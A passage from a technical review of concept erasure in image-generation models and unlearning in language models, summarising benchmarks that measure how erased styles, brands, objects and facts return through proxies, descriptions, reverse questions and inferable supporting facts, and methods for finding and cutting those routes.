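Scores varied widely between artists, which the averages do not show. For Van Gogh, seven methods scored exactly zero, which implies that the checks found his style in every picture, and two more scored below 0.02. For Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy illustrator, all 11 methods scored between 0.55 and 0.92. Fuchi and Takagi had to write the Rutkowski prompts by hand. The difference is probably because phrases such as "starry night" are strongly associated with Van Gogh, while few ordinary words are as strongly associated with Rutkowski. If so, how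 much an erased style leaks depends on the words that appear with it in captions as well as on the method.

One of the Van Gogh prompts describes a lone oak "reaching into a swirling starry night of vibrant orange and yellow". Swirling skies are part of Van Gogh's style, so the prompt partly describes the style itself. The plain prompt "painting of starry night" is better evidence of a proxy.

Some erased objects and people also returned through indirect prompts. SPM's erasure of "cat" scored 0.97 on prompts containing the word and zero on indirect prompts. ESD's erasure of Donald Trump also scored 0.97 and zero, although SPM's scored 0.76 on the indirect prompts about him. Eight methods scored zero on indirect prompts for "dog", but most of them had also largely failed on prompts containing the word, so their zeros aren't evidence about proxies.

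### Descriptions that avoid the name

*EMMA* covers more concepts, 206 in all, and reports results for the unedited models alongside the edited ones. ChatGPT wrote synonyms, one-sentence descriptions and longer descriptions of each target, all without its name. Its long description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The benchmark's erasing score is the share of pictures without the target. Subtracting it from 100 gives the share in which the target still appears:

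| Pictures showing the target (%) | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Objects, ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| Objects, UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| Objects, MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Brand logos, unedited | 42.7 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| Brand logos, ESD | 9.9 | 7.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| Brand logos, UCE | 6.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
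| Brand logos, MACE | 10.2 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 10.5 |

After MACE edits, prompts that named an object almost never produced it, but nearly 30 per cent of the long descriptions still did, down from 77 per cent before. The edits weakened descriptions much less than names. UCE was worse than MACE at blocking names and slightly better at blocking descriptions, so ranking methods by named prompts can be misleading.

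Most of these descriptions are aliases. Four native English speakers matched a sample of them to the right concept, out of five options, more than 90 per cent of the time. *EMMA* therefore shows that an edit targeting a concept's name often misses other expressions for the same concept. It provides less evidence about words like "jockey" that mean something else.

The figures for objects are also rough. The program that detected the objects agreed with human labels 97 per cent of the time on pictures from the unedited model, but only 65 to 70 per cent on pictures from edited models, presumably because half-erased objects are harder to classify. The two alternatives the researchers tried did worse.

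More than 92 per cent of the celebrity descriptions failed to produce the right person even on the unedited model, so erasure had little left to remove. The failure rate of at least 97 per cent after erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE is therefore weak evidence that these methods worked.

Artists' styles have the same problem. The unedited model produced the right style from only 11 per cent of the long descriptions, and ESD reduced this to 4.5 per cent. Fuchi and Takagi found that styles return easily, but they looked for prompts that worked, whereas *EMMA* averages over 40 artists and includes descriptions that never worked. A typical description of a style is unlikely to bring it back, but a user who has found a phrase that works can often keep using it after the erasure.

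### Brands, logos and product design

In *EMMA*'s tests on 30 brand logos, UCE removed about 85 per cent of the logo appearances produced by prompts that named the brand, but only about 31 per cent of those produced by short descriptions. After the edit, a description produced the logo about twice as often as the brand's name did. The descriptions covered shapes, colours and lettering, as in "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem" for Converse.

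Brands can also return through much more general words. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak et al., 2025) uses "German car" as an indirect prompt for BMW. Similarly, Fuchi and Takagi asked the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a guitarist in front of "a landmark of Paris" and got the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe, which dominate pictures of Paris even though the city has many other landmarks.

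Their benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts use its name and up to 100 rely on indirect attributes. They kept a prompt only if an automatic captioner and human reviewers confirmed that it produced the brand before any erasure. A vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, scored each picture by choosing one of the 12 brands or "no brand".

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MACE and both versions of ESD reduced the share of pictures with the brand from about 47 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent. UCE reduced it from 54 to 32 per cent on Stable Diffusion XL. EraseAnything, designed for models like FLUX, reduced it only from 70 to 58 per cent on FLUX. Some methods removed more, but usually by ruining the pictures. SDD left the brand in 1 per cent of its pictures, but they scored under 3 per cent for similarity to the originals.

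Roughly two thirds of the prompts leave out the brand's name, so leakage may account for much of what remained. Malarz and colleagues combine the results for prompts with and without the name, so we can't tell how much. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), UCE suppressed four of the brands in 93 per cent of cases on a subset of the prompts, apparently those that name the brands. UCE's much weaker result on the full set would fit leakage, but the two tests used different models and judges. Malarz and colleagues' judge also detected a brand in about a fifth of unbranded pictures, so some of the remaining brands may not have been there.

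Malarz and colleagues also painted over the logos in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. Their judge still identified every car as a BMW, presumably from the shape of the grille and the body. The test did not involve concept erasure, but it suggests that an edit that removed only the badge would leave the brand recognisable.

The words used to erase a concept can matter as much as the words in the prompt. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, erased Coca-Cola from three autoregressive image models, testing two training phrases separately. After training on "Coca-Cola logo", the brand appeared in 0.2 to 5 per cent of the test pictures. After training on a description of flowing white script on a red background, it appeared in 20, 55 and 91 per cent, depending on the model, even though the description included the words "Coca-Cola". The test prompts they show all name the brand,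 so training on the description left much of the response to the name in place, which is the reverse of the usual leak.

For nudity, by contrast, a fuller description worked better than a short one on all three models. Shakibania and colleagues suggest that a broad concept benefits from wording that covers more related meanings, while a logo needs a precise phrase. Developers therefore can't assume that adding words to the target will make an erasure more thorough.

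Text can also identify a brand without naming it, for example by describing a contoured bottle with a red label and white script. In *LLM Unbranding*, Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) asked four language models questions about 20 brands and counted mentions of the brand separately from other cues that identify it, such as slogans and products. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, named the target brand in 50 per cent of its answers and gave an identifying cue in 37 per cent. When the researchers instructed it not to mention the brand, it gave the name in only 3 per cent of answers but still gave a cue in 22 per cent. Four unlearning methods did worse than the instruction, leaving the name in 39 to 54 per cent of answers.

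This is good evidence that describing a logo can still produce it after the brand's name has been erased. The evidence on slogans and general product words is thin, because the main figures mix them with prompts that name the brand. The problem may be larger in newer models. Before any erasure, the judge recognised the brand in about 49 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 75 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Most erasure experiments still use version 1.4, which draws logos so badly that some leaks may go unnoticed.

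### Categories and their members

An erased product category might also return through its brands, for example if the prompt "BMW" still produces a car. The closest large test, the SEE benchmark by Saha and colleagues, uses ordinary subclasses instead of brands. It has 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects. Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (size, colour and material), such as "small red metallic chair". Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and SPM, and generated four pictures per prompt.

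In one experiment, the researchers erased a whole category, such as "vehicle", and then asked for its members, such as "car" or "red car". A classifier recognised a vehicle in 96 per cent of the unedited model's pictures and in 92 to 95 per cent of the edited models' pictures, so erasing the category had hardly affected its members. The researchers say in one place that members evaded erasure more than 80 per cent of the time in six categories, and in another place that they did so in eight. Their detailed results show that this holds for every method in seven of 11 categories.

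These figures don't measure leakage through proxies. A car is a vehicle, so a user who asks for one after the erasure is asking directly for part of the target. The mistake is in how the developer specified the target's scope. A developer who wants all vehicles gone can look up a list of vehicles and add each one to the erase list, and almost none of these words has another meaning that the model needs to keep. But adding a proxy such as "jockey" to the list for horses could make the model lose jockeys, whom nobody asked it to forget.

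Both failures have the same mechanism, in which the edit affects one phrase and the model responds to a different one. Their remedies differ, though, and counting them together would make proxies look more powerful than the evidence shows.

Even some of the category results are hard to interpret. The 11 categories come from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and include "outdoor", "indoor" and "kitchen" as well as "vehicle" and "animal". A fork belongs in a kitchen but isn't a kind of kitchen, so a model that still draws forks after someone erases "kitchen" has arguably erased what it was meant to. It is also unclear what erasing "outdoor" should mean, since the category covers things like benches and traffic lights, yet it is among the seven with over 80 per cent evasion.

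Adding an adjective sometimes got around an erasure. After Saha and colleagues erased "bird", the edited models still drew a red bird when prompted for one. Across prompts for the target and all its variants with attributes, the target appeared in 23 to 34 per cent of pictures, compared with 93 per cent before the edit. These prompts contain the target's name, so a simple word filter would have caught them.

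### Attributes that move to another object

Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, using prompts that name two objects and give the first an attribute. The unedited model applied that attribute to the second object in about 35 per cent of pictures. After they erased the first object from the model, the rate rose to between 52 and 61 per cent, depending on the erasure method.

The model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, suggest how this happens. In a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" originally affected the bench. After the bench was erased, "wooden" affected the bird instead, and the model drew a wooden bird. Erasing one concept can therefore distort other things in the picture.

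In the attention maps, attention to the word "couch" tended to scatter over irrelevant areas such as the background when the erasure failed and the couch still appeared in the picture, but stayed more concentrated when the erasure worked. This is only a correlation, and it covers prompts that name the target.

### Erasing the variants one at a time

Variants of a target can evade erasure, so Saha and colleagues tried erasing them too. An object in their benchmark has 63 variants with attributes, from "red couch" to "small red wooden couch". When they erased all of them in a single edit, the models still generated couches. Erasing them one at a time, with each edit building on the previous one, worked better. None of the models generated a teddy bear after this sequential erasure of "teddy bear" and its variants, although the RECE and MACE models still generated something like a couch after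 the same treatment for "couch".

The order of the edits therefore matters as well as the list. But a program can generate this list, because every entry is the target's name with a few adjectives in front. Adding adjectives to the name can't produce "starry night" or "videogame, plumber".

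## Evidence from language models

Developers who erase something from a language model usually target a body of facts, such as the contents of a book series or the life of one person. Those facts can come back in two ways. A prompt may use vocabulary that belongs to the target without naming it, such as "muggle" for the Harry Potter books. Or the model may still state other facts from which anyone can work out the missing one. Like "jockey" in an image model that has had horses erased, these supporting facts are worth keeping for their own sake, whereas a model without the Harry Potter books has little other use for "muggle".

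### Erasing the Harry Potter books

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to erase the Harry Potter books from Meta's public language model Llama2-7b. They explain why training the model on the books with a penalty for every correct prediction works badly. Most words in the books have nothing to do with Harry Potter, so if a character says "My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's use of "my name is". Also, after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so a penalty on "Ron" would eventually just move the probability to "Hermione".

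The method aims to train the model on a plausible alternative for each word, the one that a model that had not been trained on the books would have predicted. It estimates that word in two ways and combines the results.

For the first estimate, they train a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them, about three million tokens in all. This reinforced model continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing before it mentions Harry Potter. A comparison of the two models' scores for each possible next token then shows which tokens belong to the books:

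$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one per token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5, so a token's score falls by five times what it gained from the extra training. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "her" scores 7 in both. "Ron" drops to 0 and "her" stays at 7, so the prediction becomes "her".

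The comparison fails if the original model already gives "Ron" a probability close to 1, since further training then raises the score for "Ron" very little. It also fails if the extra training raises "Hermione" above "Ron", because the formula then lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" with the highest score.

The second estimate relies on a dictionary. GPT-4 read passages from the books, listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to them, called anchor terms, and suggested a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model reads each passage with these substitutions, and its next-token scores replace $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula.

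In the last step, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tune the original model on the original text, with the highest-scoring generic token as the correct answer at each position. In the sentence "They directed their wands", for example, the model learns to predict "gaze" instead of "wands". To prevent sentences in which Harry introduces himself as Jon, they also left out later occurrences of an anchor term in the same block of text and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

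Eldan and Russinovich say they aimed to remove the link between Harry Potter and things like magic or Hogwarts. Giving "Harry" the embedding of "Jon" would have been much easier, but a user could undo it by swapping the names in the prompt and again in the answer.

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning would "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". On 300 prompts based on passages from the books, the model's score for familiarity with the series fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 per cent to zero. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

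Many of the test prompts were indirect. One described a forehead scar that burned on the way to the great hall. The original model continued with "Hogwarts", while the edited one wrote "the castle". The edit works on such prompts because of how the model was trained. ESD trains an image model on one short phrase, but Eldan and Russinovich trained on every position in a long text, which includes thousands of contexts that don't name Harry Potter. Their method therefore reaches many proxies without anyone listing them, as long as they occur in the training text.

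Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the edited model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" from a non-existent series about a Harry Hex. It also gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. The researchers suspect that these remnants come from sources outside the books, such as material about merchandise and the theme park, which their training text did not cover. They note that the books are unusually rich in distinctive names, so the method may work less well on non-fiction. In a plain-language account of the work, they add that the model may lose general knowledge about the series, such as the information on Wikipedia, and suggest restoring it by further fine-tuning.

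### Ten prompts about muggles and wizards

Eldan and Russinovich published the edited model and invited others to look for what remained. Shostack (2024) ran it on a home computer and reported ten prompts in *The Boy Who Survived*. Harry Potter appeared in two of the answers, one to a question about what a muggle is and the other to a question about "he who shall not be named", which is close to the books' phrase for the villain Voldemort.

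Two more answers, to nearly the same two prompts, came close to the erased concept. One run of the muggle question produced a reference to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". One run of the villain question produced a video-game character called Voldemar Grunther, a name Shostack could not find on the web.

The other six prompts produced nothing that Shostack counted. Asked for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs, the model wrote a cheerful tale about a child named Timmy. Asked twice about a boy who survived an evil wizard's attack, it gave no output the first time and described a camping trip the second. Its answers to three questions about "mudblood" were a magical creature, a term from a different video game and a general definition of a slur. Shostack did not count the last answer because the words "blood" and "slur" might produce such an answer in a model with no trace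 of the books.

Ten prompts are far too few to estimate how often the model leaks, especially since repeating a question changed the answer. Shostack also didn't run the original model for comparison. A control matters little for the two explicit answers, because a model that couldn't recall Harry Potter could not have given them. It matters more for the near misses, because a model that had never seen the books might also invent an odd name for a villain whom nobody may name. Only a comparison could show how much less likely that would be.

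Even the two explicit answers named the wrong author, one Terry Pratchett and the other Michael Scott. In those answers, the link between "muggle" and "Harry Potter" had survived, but the link to J.K. Rowling apparently had not. The leaks also came from prompts that used the series' own vocabulary, while the three prompts in ordinary words brought back nothing. Ordinary words did recover the erased concept in the "videogame, plumber" example, but three prompts can't establish much about the difference.

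Shostack ends by considering the removal of a person from a model. If a developer had removed Mark Russinovich, an answer that gave his name with a fact about him would plainly be a failure. But Russinovich is also known for discovering a hidden program on Sony's music CDs and for the book *Windows Internals*. A model asked about the discoverer of the Sony program might mention the book but not his name. Shostack doubts that anyone can easily turn intuitions about such cases into a formal test, especially for people who are not famous.

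### The target as a hidden variable

Eldan and Russinovich justified their method mostly by intuition and experiment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, give it a causal explanation. Their main example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The model should lose the fact that he was born in Rantzau but keep the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein, though both appear in the same document about him.

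They treat the facts about Wattenbach as a variable $E$ that influences both the text so far, $X$, and its continuation, $Y$. In the real world $E$ has one value, but one can imagine worlds in which he had a different life. The unlearned model should predict the continuation averaged over those worlds:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The formula has the same form as the discrimination-free insurance price, but it replaces the true facts about Wattenbach with facts drawn from people in general.

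Liu and colleagues estimate the terms in the sum by substituting another person's name in the text, prompting the model to use what it has learned about that person, and changing the name back in the output. They repeat this with several names and average the predictions. Eldan and Russinovich used a single replacement for each term and did not change the names back, which may explain why their model sometimes switched to a different subject mid-passage. Averaging over several people also made the unlearned model less likely to invent facts.

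The framework assumes that facts about all other people and places stay fixed. This lets the model keep the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein, but it also preserves any facts about other people that reveal something about Wattenbach. The causal account also fails for a sentence such as "Germany is the birth country of", where the target person is the answer. Liu and colleagues add a separate remedy for such sentences and expect few of them in most documents, which usually begin with the person's name.

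### Editing the embeddings of related words

*Who's Harry Potter?* used ordinary fine-tuning. Many later methods concentrate on the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that these methods miss knowledge stored in the embeddings, which represent each token at the model's input. The embeddings of "Hogwarts", "wand" and "Harry" may share something that identifies the series before any layer has processed the text.

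Their method, EMBER, takes 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 unrelated ones. It breaks down the embeddings of all the tokens in them into directions that small groups of tokens share. EMBER picks out the directions that belong mainly to tokens from the concept's sentences, and a language model checks the choice. The edit then subtracts these directions:

$$\mathbf{e}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

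Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of directions $\mathbf{z}_i$ that EMBER selects, $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of $\mathbf{z}_i$ in $\mathbf{e}_t$, and $\delta$ is the strength of the edit.

Suslik and colleagues tested this on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 84 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the concepts correctly, and EMBER alone reduced this to 46 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Accuracy was 70 per cent when the same tokens' embeddings were replaced with the average embedding, and 77 per cent when random noise was added, so EMBER's effect depends on which directions it removes as well as which tokens it changes.

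Adding EMBER to three existing erasure methods on two models lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concept by another 8.1 points on average, with reductions ranging from 0.6 to 14.7 points. On open-ended questions, accuracy rose slightly in four of the six combinations. With a method called CRISP on Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 2 to 10 per cent, but accuracy on similar topics recovered from 42 to 69 per cent, so erasure was slightly weaker and collateral damage was much lower. EMBER also made the concept harder to relearn.

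The results also depend on the form of the question, because a model that no longer produces an answer may still select it from a list. RMU is a method that pushes a model's activations for the target towards a random direction. After RMU, Gemma correctly answered only 7 per cent of open-ended questions about the concepts, but it chose correctly 43 per cent of the time when given four options.

EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per concept, and only tokens that appear in the concept's sentences but not in the unrelated ones. After Harry Potter was erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but asked for more context when prompted for the main character in Harry Potter. Erasing Valentine's Day had more side effects. Llama still described the scent of a rose, but it treated "romance" as a musical genre and repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film. This is the kind of damage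 one would expect from erasing a proxy, since "romantic" has many uses outside Valentine's Day. The edit is also limited to English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect that words in other languages would still bring up the concept.

These experiments are good evidence that a language model stores part of a concept in the words around it. They are weaker evidence about leakage because the results do not separate questions that name the concept from those that do not.

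### Facts that imply the target

Suppose a model has lost every word that points directly to a fact. The fact may still follow from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use a fictitious family. The target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model no longer states this, but it still states that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A rule then gives the target back:

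$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

With Camila as $X$, Wyatt as $Y$ and Xavier as $Z$, the conclusion is that Wyatt is Camila's child. (In real families he might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the rule is only a good guess outside the data set.)

Let $K$ be the set of facts in the model before unlearning and $R$ a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains $K$ and everything that anyone can derive from it by applying the rules as often as they like. If a method removes the facts $U$, it has *deeply* unlearned the target $k$ when

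$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if the model loses $k$ itself but $k$ is still in the closure.

In the example, a developer can remove either the marriage or Xavier's fatherhood. But the chosen fact may itself follow from others. If the developer removes the fatherhood and the model still contains "Xavier's child is Wyatt", a rule can restore the fatherhood. The developer also has to remove "Wyatt's mother is Camila", because it implies the target on its own. Deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten facts.

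There are usually several minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough. Wu and colleagues compare the removed facts $U$ with the minimal set $U^*$ that they match best, and calculate two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. A perfect method scores 1 on both.

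Real knowledge bases have too many gaps for this kind of test, so Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, together with 48 rules about families. They trained four language models on these facts, then used four methods to try to make the models unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target less likely, came closest. When its recall on Llama2-7b was at least 0.8, erasing one family relationship left the model with 77 per cent, on average, of the other facts it had learned about these people. The other methods usually erased more of these facts. When the researchers required only superficial unlearning, gradient ascent removed the target with little damage to the other facts.

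The standard of 0.8 recall is lenient, because any recall below 1 leaves at least one necessary fact in place, and that may be enough to derive the target. The Harry Potter method did very poorly, keeping between 7 and 21 per cent of the other facts, but this is weak evidence against the full method. Wu and colleagues implemented only the comparison with a reinforced model and left out the anchor terms, and Eldan and Russinovich had already found that the comparison alone barely worked.

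The damage was mainly to facts like the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 per cent of birth years, birthplaces and jobs at the required recall, but only about 60 per cent of family relationships. The larger models did better overall, and Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest this is because they better capture how the facts relate to each other.

### Real facts and weaker links

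Few real-world facts can be strictly deduced from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer identifies a company's chief executive but may still identify who runs operations, attends board meetings and signs decisions. These facts don't prove who the chief executive is, but together they are strong evidence.

The researchers chose 200 target facts from a large knowledge base built on Wikipedia and similar sources, keeping to facts that the model held with confidence. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts up to three steps away from each target and collected those it still confirmed. Another language model, instructed to ignore everything else it had learned, then rated from 0 to 5 how well the collected facts supported the target. Its ratings agreed well with those of three doctoral students on a sample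 of 50 targets. The final score is the relative drop in this rating, so 1 means no support remains and 0 means the rating has not changed.

For most combinations of model and method, the score was at least 20 per cent lower than for the target fact alone, and for more than half it was over 30 per cent lower. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little. One method's score on Llama fell 74 per cent, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the method had hardly unlearned anything in the first place. The drops are more informative for methods that seemed to work. The score for SCRUB, which trains a new copy of the model to differ from the original on the target and match it elsewhere, fell from 0.715 to 0.516 on Qwen2.5-7B in one setting.

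One target was the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact, but it still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge considered the target inferable from these two facts. A stricter judge might not, since an architect can work for a company without designing all its buildings. Allowing such uncertain inferences makes the test more realistic than a set of rules, but the results depend on how readily the judge accepts them.

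SCRUB on Qwen also produced the highest score, 0.94, but the model afterwards gave unchanged answers about only 61 per cent of nearby facts. The trade-off was less severe on Llama with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the original answers less likely relative to a frozen copy of the model. NPO scored 0.585 and left 94 per cent of the nearby answers unchanged.

### Asking the edited model indirectly

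In the work on supporting facts, someone outside the model puts the facts together. The edited model might also give the answer itself when a question leaves out the name, which would be closer to leakage in an image model. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The indirect version refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead, and the reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

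They trained Llama-3.2-3B to unlearn the facts using direct questions only. A fact counts as retained if any of several wordings brings it out.

| Share of facts retained (%) | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Correct on other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92 | 92 | 100 | 51 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 47 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 41 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
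| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 46 |

RMU looks almost perfect on direct questions, but it fails to suppress most facts when the questions leave out the shuttle's name. Its side effects suggest that this is because the edit was tied to the spelling of the name. The edited model misbehaved whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, whatever the subject, but not when the word was in lower case. Similarly, ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him.

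Other methods also damaged uses of the word "Challenger" unrelated to the disaster. After training on direct questions, most of the edited models gave gibberish or a wrong answer when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word. Answers about the shuttle's earlier flights also got worse. Peleg and colleagues call the underlying difficulty asymmetric generalisation. After training on a few questions, a model has to forget the same facts in every possible wording while retaining everything else, which nobody can list.

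They then added reverse questions and a better selection of facts to preserve, but kept the indirect questions out of the training. This helped every method except RMU, which still left 68 per cent of the facts retrievable through direct or indirect questions. With NPO, the figure fell to 12 per cent, and to zero on reverse questions. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to give a normal refusal about the target and to match the original model's responses elsewhere. The resulting model retained none of the 25 facts under any of the three kinds of question and lost less than one percentage point on other topics. After it had unlearned four topics in a row, 3 per cent of the facts remained. These topics are small and well defined, with 25 facts each, and the method has not been tested on anything as large as a book series.

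In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) also trained only on direct questions, using facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, a question with an extra step might ask which physicist who developed relativity won one. They scored each answer from 0, for a full match with the correct answer, to 1, for no overlap.

Reversing the question was again the most effective way to recover facts. On Mistral-7B, gradient ascent raised the unlearning score for direct questions from 0.25 to 0.99, but the score for reverse questions went from 0.36 to 0.32, so the edit had not weakened the model's answers to them. Multi-step questions scored 0.78 after the edit, but the unedited model already scored 0.58 on them. Small models often fail multi-step questions about facts they have stored, and these failures can make an edit look deeper than it was.

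Dahal and colleagues' method, NEDS, combines NPO with training that preserves ten closely related facts. On Llama-3-8B, NEDS scored 1.00 on direct, reworded and multi-step questions and 0.73 on reverse ones, while NPO alone scored 0.64 on direct questions and 0.21 on reverse ones. For keeping other facts, NEDS scored 0.70, close to the unedited model's 0.73. NPO scored 0.94, well above both, so this measure probably reflects the wording of answers as well as their content. The researchers also chose these other facts to be more than three links away from the target's answer, so the score provides little evidence about damage to closer facts.

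### Cutting the supporting paths

If supporting facts can restore a target, a developer might unlearn some of them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which ones. Its example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister in the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost this fact may still state that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

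The method, DUMIC, starts by asking the model about Ron and collecting the people and things in its answer. It adds names decoded from the model's intermediate activations, because an answer includes only some of what the model associates with Ron. It checks how each name relates to him, repeats the process from there and records every path that reaches Ginny. Another language model discards paths that don't support the target.

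DUMIC then looks for a set of facts whose removal would break every remaining path. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and picks the set with the lowest total weight, which computer scientists call a minimum cut. Suppose the confidences are 0.9 for Arthur as Ron's father, 0.6 for Arthur as Ginny's father, 0.8 for Molly as Ron's mother and 0.7 for Molly as Ginny's mother. One fact must be removed from each path, and the pair with the lowest total is the two facts about Ginny, at 1.3. The model therefore loses both of Ginny's parents and keeps Ron's, so that it can't use them to infer that Ron is her brother.

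Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two models, using five unlearning methods, two of which are in the table. The first figure in each cell is how much the supporting paths weakened, out of a maximum of 1, and the second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model and method | Unlearning the target only | With all supporting facts | With the minimum cut |
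|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 88.5% | 0.96 / 70.7% | 0.93 / 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with retained data | 0.56 / 94.8% | 0.95 / 61.3% | 0.88 / 89.1% |
| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 88.8% | 1.00 / 0.0% | 0.69 / 90.5% |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO with retained data | 0.39 / 92.6% | 1.00 / 19.6% | 0.58 / 84.4% |

Gradient ascent got a perfect score on Gemma by ruining the model, which also scored zero on a test of general reasoning. The minimum cut avoids this damage but leaves the supporting paths much stronger on Gemma than on Qwen. Even unlearning the target alone weakened the paths considerably, because the edits also changed related facts that nobody had selected.

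A cut can break only the paths that the search has found. DUMIC found at least one valid path for 93 per cent of the targets on Gemma and 96 per cent on Qwen. But it found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Performance also fell with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, and the seven novels contain far more than 200 facts.

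## Methods that find the proxies and erase them too

A developer who has erased "horse" and still gets horses for "jockey" can add "jockey" to the erase list. But someone first has to find the word and decide whether it belongs there. DUMIC does both for facts in a language model. Methods for image models do both with longer word lists, graphs, pictures or repeated searches. Most of these methods are better at finding aliases and instances than proxies, and their tests rarely separate the three.

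### Longer lists of words

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, used ESD to erase nudity with one word, then with four, seven and ten, all closely related sexual terms. On a set of prompts likely to produce nudity, the failure rate fell from 20.4 per cent with one word to 11.0, 4.2 and 3.4 per cent. Some of these prompts, such as one about a woman with a stomach ache, contain none of the ten words, so the longer list's effect was not limited to prompts that use its words.

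The last three words hardly helped, and pictures matched ordinary prompts slightly less well. The researchers conclude that a finite set of words cannot fully represent a visual concept. They also found nudity in pictures prompted by "rhodesian" and "birth". Few people would think to put "birth" on a list of words to erase, and erasing it would make the model worse.

TICoE, which Li and colleagues present in *Beyond Text Prompts*, has a language model write the list. For "church" it includes "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". At each training step, the program mixes the embeddings $e_i$ of these descriptions in random proportions and trains against the mixture, much as ESD trains against a single name:

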